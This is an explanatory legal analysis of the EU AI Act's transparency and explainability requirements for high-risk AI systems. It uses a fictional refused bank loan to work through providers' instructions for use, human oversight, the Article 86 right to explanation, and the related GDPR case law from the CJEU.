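# Explainability standards for AI and the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems

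## What counts as a high-risk AI system, and what is an explanation of one?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems largely unregulated, and places its heaviest continuing duties, including transparency, on the "high-risk" systems in between. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, says transparency is needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision or prediction, so they struggle to judge whether it has unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in hiring or in a claim for public benefits. Explainability standards are technical documents that set out how developers can make such systems understandable. The Act relies on standards for detail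 that its articles leave out.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €15,000 loan to replace the heating in her house. The bank runs her income, debts and payment record through scoring software bought from a vendor. The software returns a low score, a loan officer looks at it, and the bank turns her down.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, contains the definitions that apply to this case. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system, or had it developed, and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and in a professional capacity. The applicant is an affected person, someone the bank makes a decision about with the system's help. The Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union", but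 its list of definitions does not include the term.

A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it under its own name is both its provider and its deployer. A bank that buys a model takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. If a credit agency runs the software and sells the scores to banks, the agency is the deployer, even though the banks still make the decisions.

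### Two routes to high-risk status

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. A system is high-risk under this route if it is either such a product itself or intended by its provider as a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission's overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

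The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars, trains and aircraft. The Act's requirements apply to Section B products only through the law of each sector. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

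The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the listed uses count. They include filtering job applications, scoring exams, assessing eligibility for welfare benefits and helping to examine asylum claims. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score.

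The scope of each entry is partly a matter of interpretation. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidance with practical examples, and the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the best available indication of how regulators will read the Act.

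The European Commission reads point 5(b) as covering the loan for the heating, but fairly small changes to the facts would exclude it. Loans and mortgages are essential services, but holiday loans and premium credit cards are not. Software sold solely for scoring holiday loans is therefore not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the vendor also sells it for scoring essential loans. Point 5(b) covers software that scores applicants and sets their interest rate in one process, but not software that only sets the rate, even if it uses a credit score. Software that scores companies is also excluded. The same applies to a tool that helps applicants with the form and shows them how particular answers affect their chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the scoring, although such feedback is itself a kind of explanation.

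A system's risk class depends on the purpose the provider intends for it, so the provider cannot lower the class by having a human, such as the loan officer, sign off the result. The provider also cannot split one scoring system into several modules and have each classified alone if together they influence the decision.

There is one main exemption. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions has to hold:

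- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" does more than this.
- The system improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in it, without arriving at a materially different result.
- The system detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
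- The system prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or retrieving the relevant legal provisions, and makes no recommendation on the case.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Its draft is less clear on what happens when a system meets a condition but still poses some risk. The Commission rules out any separate assessment of risk, but it also wants each condition read in light of whether the system materially influences the decision. Providers with borderline products will probably argue over the second instruction.

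The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health or economic situation. Credit scoring does this, so the vendor in the loan case cannot use the exemption. The rule can also apply when the people being profiled are not the system's main subject. In one of the draft's examples, a system that checks hiring decisions for deviations from company policy loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Article 6(3) therefore mostly exempts clerical software, while systems that rate individuals, which are the ones people are most likely to want explained, stay in the high-risk class.

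### When the rules apply

The requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council say the dates moved because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and because member states were late in setting up the authorities that will supervise the rules. They argue that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs by more than was justified. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also names missing standards as a reason. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law.

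For the loan applicant, the delay may last much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. The European Parliament and Council apply this test to a system's type and model, not to individual copies. If the vendor first sells its scoring software in March 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the same model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those used by private banks have no final deadline.

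### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Once the rules apply, Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and Article 86 lets some affected people demand an explanation. Article 50 separately requires disclosure of chatbots and marking of AI-generated content. Article 3, the Act's list of definitions, does not define transparency, interpretability, explainability or explanation. Recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability" but defines neither term.

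Transparency means that the provider discloses what the system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow, from its structure, how inputs lead to outputs. Explainability is the capacity to account for an output in terms a person can understand, whether or not the model itself is easy to follow. A vendor could give the bank a hundred pages on its data and error rates, and the loan officer might still not know why this applicant scored 412. Another vendor could list reasons for every score without disclosing its error rates.

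*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) uses the words in nearly this way. In it, transparency means documentation and disclosure over the system's lifecycle, and a model is interpretable if people can understand it from its structure without any added explanation method. Many other authors define the terms differently. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), interpretability refers mainly to explanations produced by an added method, which is close to the opposite. That chapter takes its scheme from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, but what it calls explainability is roughly what Lipton called interpretability. According to a footnote added after publication, another of its definitions of explainability was a definition of interpretability in the original.

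*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a scheme for checking compliance, groups explainability, traceability, disclosure and interpretability under transparency. It treats interpretability largely as a matter of plain language, and one of its checks is whether technical terms are explained. Yet it labels the check for explainability "local interpretability". *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that authors often use interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and proposes its own definitions.

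Formal standards differ on how much explanation transparency requires. In ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, transparency means that appropriate information about a system is available to the people concerned, while explainability means that the system can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes part of explainability in its definition of transparency. It requires that the information concern the causes of a decision and be meaningful to whoever receives it. A provider could therefore meet the ISO definition of transparency but not the IEEE one.

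This matters for compliance because people read their own vocabulary into the law. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), the Act "explicitly requires transparency and explainability" and obliges providers to make systems interpretable by users and affected parties. Article 13 is narrower. It requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. A loan officer can interpret a score of 412 without knowing how the model works if she knows that, say, one in five borrowers with that score defaults. The same paper is more convincing when it observes that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis that similarly found the Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific metrics.

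### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the vendor's system is a simple scorecard. Everyone starts with 600 points, loses 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and gains 10 for each full year in the current job, and the bank lends at 580 or above. The applicant has missed two payments and has been in her job for three years:

600 − (2 × 40) + (3 × 10) = 550

This model is interpretable, and the sum is the explanation. The officer can also see that the applicant would have reached 590 and got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Lipton uses "simulatability" to mean that a person can work through a model from start to finish. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* lists it as one of three aspects of transparency, along with decomposability, where each part of the model has its own meaning, and algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure.

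Now suppose that the software calculates the score by adding the results of several hundred decision trees. Working through that sum would teach a person little. The vendor can instead supply a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after the model is built. Such a method might attribute a 70-point drop in the score to missed payments and a 25-point drop to short employment. Unlike the scorecard's arithmetic, these figures are only estimates of what the model did, so they may misstate it.

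Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as missed payments weighing more than any other input across all applicants. With the scorecard, the same rule supplies both. With the trees, the two can differ. Missed payments may matter most overall while her short time in the job counted most against this applicant, in which case even an accurate global explanation would mislead her about her own case.

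Explanations also differ in when they can be given. Before any decision, the vendor can describe to the bank how the system works in general, and the bank can pass some of that on to prospective applicants. Nobody can explain a person's result until the system has scored that person. The term "post-hoc" can be confusing here because it means after the model is built, not after the decision. The bank's software could run a post-hoc method within seconds of the score and show the officer the explanation before she decides.

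Explanations also differ in who receives them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes the transparency the Act requires of providers from the explanations owed to affected individuals. In the loan case, the vendor informs the bank, and the applicant deals only with the bank. If the vendor has not given the bank the means to explain a score, the bank can tell her little about it.

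## What must providers tell the businesses and authorities that use their systems?

Article 13 obliges the vendor to inform only the bank, so the loan applicant cannot rely on it, although some papers describe it as giving rights to the people a system affects. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86 and data protection law. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 13, so vendors of credit-scoring software will have to comply with the text in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version from December 2027.

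### How transparent is transparent enough?

Article 13(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it ...". Its second sentence ties the type and degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers under Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27), rather than setting a fixed level. The bank's duties there include following the vendor's instructions, having competent staff oversee the system and watching for risks. If the loan officer cannot tell from what the vendor supplies when to distrust a score, the bank cannot oversee the system properly, and the vendor has probably not met Article 13(1).

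The answer also depends on who the deployer is. Risk analysts at a large bank may be able to interpret a score that means little to the staff of a small credit union. The Act does not say which of them the provider should write for.

### The instructions for use

Providers explain their systems mainly through the instructions for use, which must accompany every high-risk system. Article 13(2) requires the information in them to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. It is hard to be both concise and complete, and *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025, for the think tank CERRE) notes that the Act does not specify how much detail deployers should get. Schnurr thinks providers should give them a selection from the technical file, because a summary is easier to use and full detail could expose trade secrets,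 a concern for which he cites a 2024 paper by Luca Nannini.

Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use. The table below pairs each item with a line the loan vendor might write. The company and all the figures are fictional, and the software is the version that adds up several hundred decision trees.

| Clause of 13(3) | What the provider must state | Extract from the loan system's instructions |
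|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its name and contact details | Muster Scoring GmbH, Cologne, compliance desk. |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | The system estimates how likely a private applicant for a loan of €1,000 to €50,000 is to fall 90 days behind within a year. Do not use it for business loans. |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | In tests that paired a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, the defaulter had the lower score 81% of the time. Expect worse results for applicants with less than a year of credit history. |
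| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | If another lender has wrongly recorded a payment as missed, a reliable applicant may score below your cut-off. |
| (b)(iv) | "Where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output | With each score, the system lists the four inputs that lowered it most and estimates the points lost to each. A separate method produces these estimates, and they can be wrong. |
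| (b)(v) | "When appropriate", performance for particular people or groups | For applicants under 25, the figure of 81% falls to 74%. |
| (b)(vi) | "When appropriate", specifications for input data, or relevant facts about training and test data | Enter monthly income after tax, in euros. The training data are loans made in Germany and Austria from 2018 to 2024. |
| (b)(vii) | "Where applicable", information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Of every 100 past borrowers who scored 540 to 559, nine defaulted. Treat a score within 15 points of your cut-off as uncertain. |
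| (c) | Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | The provider retrains the model every January on the same kinds of input. |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | The officer sees the application data beside the score and can override the score, giving a reason. |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Install updates within 30 days. Support for this version ends in 2032. |
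| (f) | "Where relevant", how to collect, store and interpret the logs | The log records every input, score and override. Export it monthly. |

Some of the required information, such as accuracy, is hard to provide. A credit-scoring vendor can measure accuracy by waiting to see who defaults, but it never learns whether the applicants whom banks refused would have repaid. Accuracy is even harder to measure in hiring because, as Schnurr points out, it is unclear from whose perspective, or on what basis, a choice of candidate would be correct. An accuracy figure for recruitment software therefore depends on whose judgement the provider treats as the right answer.

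Providers can build on model cards, the short documents many developers already publish on a model's purpose, data and test results. Schnurr finds that a complete model card can cover items (i), (iv) and (vi), the accuracy figures in (ii) and perhaps part of (vii). But it usually has too little on risks, the circumstances that make performance worse and results for particular groups. It also describes only the model, while the bank needs to know what the surrounding software does, such as whether it automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. Schnurr would add all of this and a list of changes with each new version.

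### "Where applicable"

Items (iv) and (vii) of point (b) bear most directly on explanation. Item (iv) concerns what the system itself can supply "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", while item (vii) concerns what the provider tells the deployer so that the deployer can interpret the output. In the extract, the list of four inputs falls under (iv) and the default rate under (vii).

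Both items apply only "where applicable". For item (iv), the phrase could mean "where the system has such a capability". A vendor whose software has no explanation function would then have nothing to describe, and this item would not require it to build one. The phrase could also mean "where the deployer needs one". The first, narrower reading fits the wording better, because a provider can only describe capabilities that exist. Items (v) and (vi) use "when appropriate", which calls for a judgement about what would be useful, whereas "where applicable" reads more like a question of fact.

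The qualifier is odder in item (vii), since Article 13(1) requires without exception that deployers be able to interpret the output. Perhaps it is meant for systems whose output needs no interpretation, such as a safety component that shuts a valve, but it seems unlikely to exempt the provider of a credit-scoring system.

### The technical file

Authorities see much more than the bank does. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date, so that authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale, can check compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, the test reports and the provider's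 risk management.

Annex IV requires the provider to assess which human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret its outputs. A vendor that gives the bank no explanation function must therefore still show that it considered what the bank's staff would need to interpret the outputs.

Article 11 gives the bank no right to see this file. The vendor keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market and hands it over when an authority makes a reasoned request. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. A company that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises.

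### People who oversee the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It must supply the system so that the overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14(4)(c) mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output.

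Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This requirement is modest, and the vendor could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning that an officer who handles forty applications a day would soon stop reading. A more serious design might require her to record her own view of the application before she sees the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether showing her the reasons for the score would make her more careful or more trusting, and Article 14 does not assume either result.

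For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What deployers must do with the information

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions when using the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

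The bank must also use the vendor's information, where applicable, in its data protection impact assessment. Because the system scores credit, Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, taking the same information into account. If the vendor leaves out the weaker accuracy for applicants under 25, the bank may not realise that young applicants face a particular risk, and its assessment will be wrong.

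The table lists the main disclosures among all these parties.

| Who | Tells whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a model or component | Provider | Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement (Article 25) | The Act sets no time |
| Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation (Articles 11, 18 and 21) | On reasoned request, for ten years |
| Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use (Article 13) | With the system |
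| Provider | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Corrective action on a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) | When it acts, which must be immediately |
| Deployer | Provider or distributor, and the authority | That using the system as instructed may pose a risk (Article 26) | Without undue delay |
| Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor, and authorities | A serious incident (Article 26) | Immediately |
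| Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit scoring or of life and health insurance pricing | Authority | Results of the fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Once they have completed it |
| Employer | Workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will apply to them (Article 26) | Before use |
| Deployer of an Annex III system | People it makes decisions about | That it uses the system (Article 26) | The Act sets no time |
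| Deployer of most Annex III systems | Affected person | An explanation (Article 86) | After an adverse decision |

A provider that breaches Article 13, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Does Article 13 require explanation methods?

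None of these clauses names SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. Commentators disagree about whether the Act still requires such a method or whether good documentation and a well-designed interface are enough.

Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, took the second view in 2023. Schnurr summarises their paper as saying that the Act does not mandate explainable AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. He reaches a similar conclusion about the final Act, arguing that information on a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits will generally let deployers interpret its outputs. He would require an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation only where a system's risks cannot otherwise be reduced, and would leave guidelines or standards for each field to identify those cases.

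His reasons are both technical and legal. He writes that models people can follow are often less accurate, that post-hoc methods can misstate what a model did, and that people change their decisions in response to explanations even when the explanations are wrong. In some cases, he thinks it would help more to tell the deployer how uncertain the system is about an output. These are serious objections to a blanket requirement. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, but CERRE's project had support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and other members, including two telecoms regulators, and companies that sell AI systems have an obvious interest in the reading that costs them less.

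The Joint Research Centre paper supports this reading less than it seems to, because it analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal contained neither item (b)(iv) nor item (b)(vii), and gave affected people no right to an explanation. Schnurr says that the paper concerns the draft, but the paper's conclusion cannot establish the meaning of clauses added later.

*Transparent AI*, by contrast, takes the Act to require explainability outright. The final text offers some support for that view. Article 13(1) governs how providers design a system as well as what they write about it. Item (b)(iv) uses the word "explain". Point (d) requires providers to describe "the technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", without the qualifier "where applicable". Finally, under Article 86, the bank may have to give the applicant the main elements of its decision,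 which will be difficult if the vendor has told it nothing about individual scores.

Each of these arguments has a reply. A display of default rates is also a technical measure that helps with interpretation. Item (b)(iv) includes the qualifier, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. Article 86 is outside Section 3, so the second sentence of Article 13(1) does not link the vendor's transparency to the bank's duty towards the applicant. Schnurr adds that Article 86 concerns the system's role in the procedure, not its output. This is incomplete, because the article also covers "the main elements of the decision taken".

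The loan case suggests that the need for an explanation method depends partly on how many inputs the system uses. Suppose the applicant never missed a payment, but her previous bank recorded two by mistake. If the vendor supplies only default rates, the officer sees a score of 550, reads that nine in a hundred such borrowers default, and refuses the loan. If the software lists missed payments as the main reason for the low score, the officer may ask about them and find the mistake. But she might also find it if the screen showed the payment record beside the score and the instructions warned that errors there are common. Documentation and a good interface can therefore be enough when there are only a handful of inputs, but an officer can't check three hundred and needs something that points to the ones that mattered.

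Article 13 is therefore best read as requiring a result and letting the provider choose how to achieve it. A simple scorecard can comply without an added explanation method. Some complex systems probably cannot, and the fact that the Act does not mention SHAP does not excuse their providers.

### The Commission's guidelines

Official guidance could narrow this disagreement. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no deadline. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice of the Commission's plans, includes guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on provider and deployer obligations in its list for 2026. Neither set appears to have come out by early December.

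The documents the Commission published in 2026 are easy to mistake for them. The Commission's May draft deals only with classification, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, by the lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), noted that guidance on compliance would follow. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on "transparency obligations" in July, but these concern Article 50.

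On 16 November the European Commission opened a consultation on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that banks and public bodies must carry out. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, an accompanying draft notice gives guidance on how a deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations. Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

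The guidelines on Article 13 must also take account of the relevant harmonised standards. According to European Parliament Research, only the quality management standard had come out by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A vendor designing scoring software now has to decide for itself whether its customers need an explanation function, and to defend that decision in its technical file.

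## When can a person affected by a decision demand an explanation?

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain the refusal to the applicant, even if its vendor has not supplied the means to do so. Two EU laws can require this. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that software makes more or less alone. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the usual argument that people need such rights because they cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory refusal without knowing why an algorithm led to it.

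### The conditions in Article 86

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover Annex I products, so a patient cannot use it merely because AI in a medical device contributed to a diagnosis. It would usually not cover a refused holiday loan either, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not treat software sold only for scoring such loans as high-risk.

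The right to an explanation also does not cover systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warned that companies could use the exemption to avoid explaining their decisions. Authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get round the rules, but someone has to notice the misclassification first. The loan applicant does not face this problem, because the exemption never covers credit scoring.

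The deployer must also have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. The system need not have decided alone, so a bank cannot avoid Article 86 by having a loan officer sign the refusal. The article would not apply if the officer never looked at the score and refused because the applicant had forged a payslip. Article 86 does not specify how much the output must influence the decision in cases between these two.

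The same words cause more trouble when the deployer is a credit agency that sells scores to banks, because the bank takes the decision. Read literally, Article 86 gives the applicant no claim against the agency or the bank unless a court treats the score itself as a decision.

The decision must produce legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect the person. Article 22 of the GDPR uses almost the same words, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The refused loan should therefore qualify.

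The last condition is that the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan applicant does not have to prove the harm, but she must connect it to one of those three interests. There is no fundamental right to a loan, but she could say that she suspects discrimination or misuse of her personal data. An applicant who merely thinks the bank was too cautious might not qualify, although the bank would struggle to reject her request on that ground because the test depends on what she believes.

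### What Article 86 gives, and when it gives way

Someone who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In the loan case, the system's role includes whether the officer could override the score. The main elements are the bank's reasons, some of which may have nothing to do with the software. If the officer thought the applicant's rent left too little for the instalments, the bank should tell her so even if the system did not use rent as an input.

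Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the explanation, and it does not entitle the affected person to a new decision. Under Article 85, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not guarantee that it will obtain an explanation for her. Simona Demkova argues in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* that the right is inadequate as currently worded, and calls for an integrated remedy.

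Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions that follow from EU law, or from national law that complies with it. A member state might, for example, let its police withhold an explanation during an investigation.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. If the GDPR entitles the applicant to part of an explanation, Article 86 covers only the rest. Consumer credit law may also take priority. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, notes that the Consumer Credit Directive requires information similar to what the GDPR requires.

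### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The Digital Omnibus made it hard to say when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, but one exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the exceptions, so on this wording it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

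Commentary supports both dates. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendments change only the dates of obligations they specifically address, which favours August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives December 2027 for the obligations of providers and deployers of Annex III systems, which favours the later date if those obligations include the duty to explain. Before the amendment, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gave 2 August 2027 as the expected start date for Article 86. That was then the date for Annex I products, which Article 86 does not cover.

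The reasons for the delay favour applying Article 86 from the earlier date. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and guidance, but a bank can tell someone why it refused a loan without a technical standard. Article 86 also refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can look up that list. In favour of the later date, only Article 6 gives "high-risk" its legal meaning. The exemption in Article 6(3) is also postponed, so if Article 86 already applied, it would be unclear whether it covered the clerical software that the exemption will later remove.

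The dispute may not matter, because Article 111(2) gives a grace period to operators, including deployers, of systems that went on the market before December 2027. Its exceptions cover practices banned by Article 5 and systems intended for public authorities, so they do not affect a private bank's scoring software. A private bank that refuses a loan now can therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it under either reading of Article 113, and it could make the same argument in 2035 if the vendor never significantly changes the software's design.

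The applicant could reply that the recital on this grace period discusses selling and certifying systems but does not mention explaining decisions. But the article is broader, and a recital cannot override it. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, already contains a model letter for Article 86 requests. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR as well.

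### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that this formal right to contest exists only for solely automated decisions.

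Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data, whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same kind of information without being asked. Because all three articles use the same wording, some lawyers argued that a general description of the system would satisfy Article 15 as well. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since rejected that view, after first deciding what counts as an automated decision.

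### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors behind the score and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

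In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and the effect was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

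The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally would not have the information.

The CJEU's definition of a decision does not depend on who calculates the score. The bank in the loan case could still argue that the ruling covers only scores from a separate agency, because it runs the software itself. How its loan officer uses the score probably matters more. If she refuses nearly everyone who scores below 580, the score is in effect the decision. The decision is not solely automated if she studies each file and often departs from the score. The system's logs record her overrides, so they would be good evidence of how she uses it.

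### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained her score properly. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the result the operator had acted on.

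The customer then tried to enforce the ruling, and a court in Vienna had to work out what the company should hand over. A court-appointed expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

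In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand either. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

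The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. They left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough in her case. The legal scholar Tristan Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, takes the passage as support for using counterfactuals to explain opaque systems more widely, though he notes that the unusual facts of the case shaped it. The ruling permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them.

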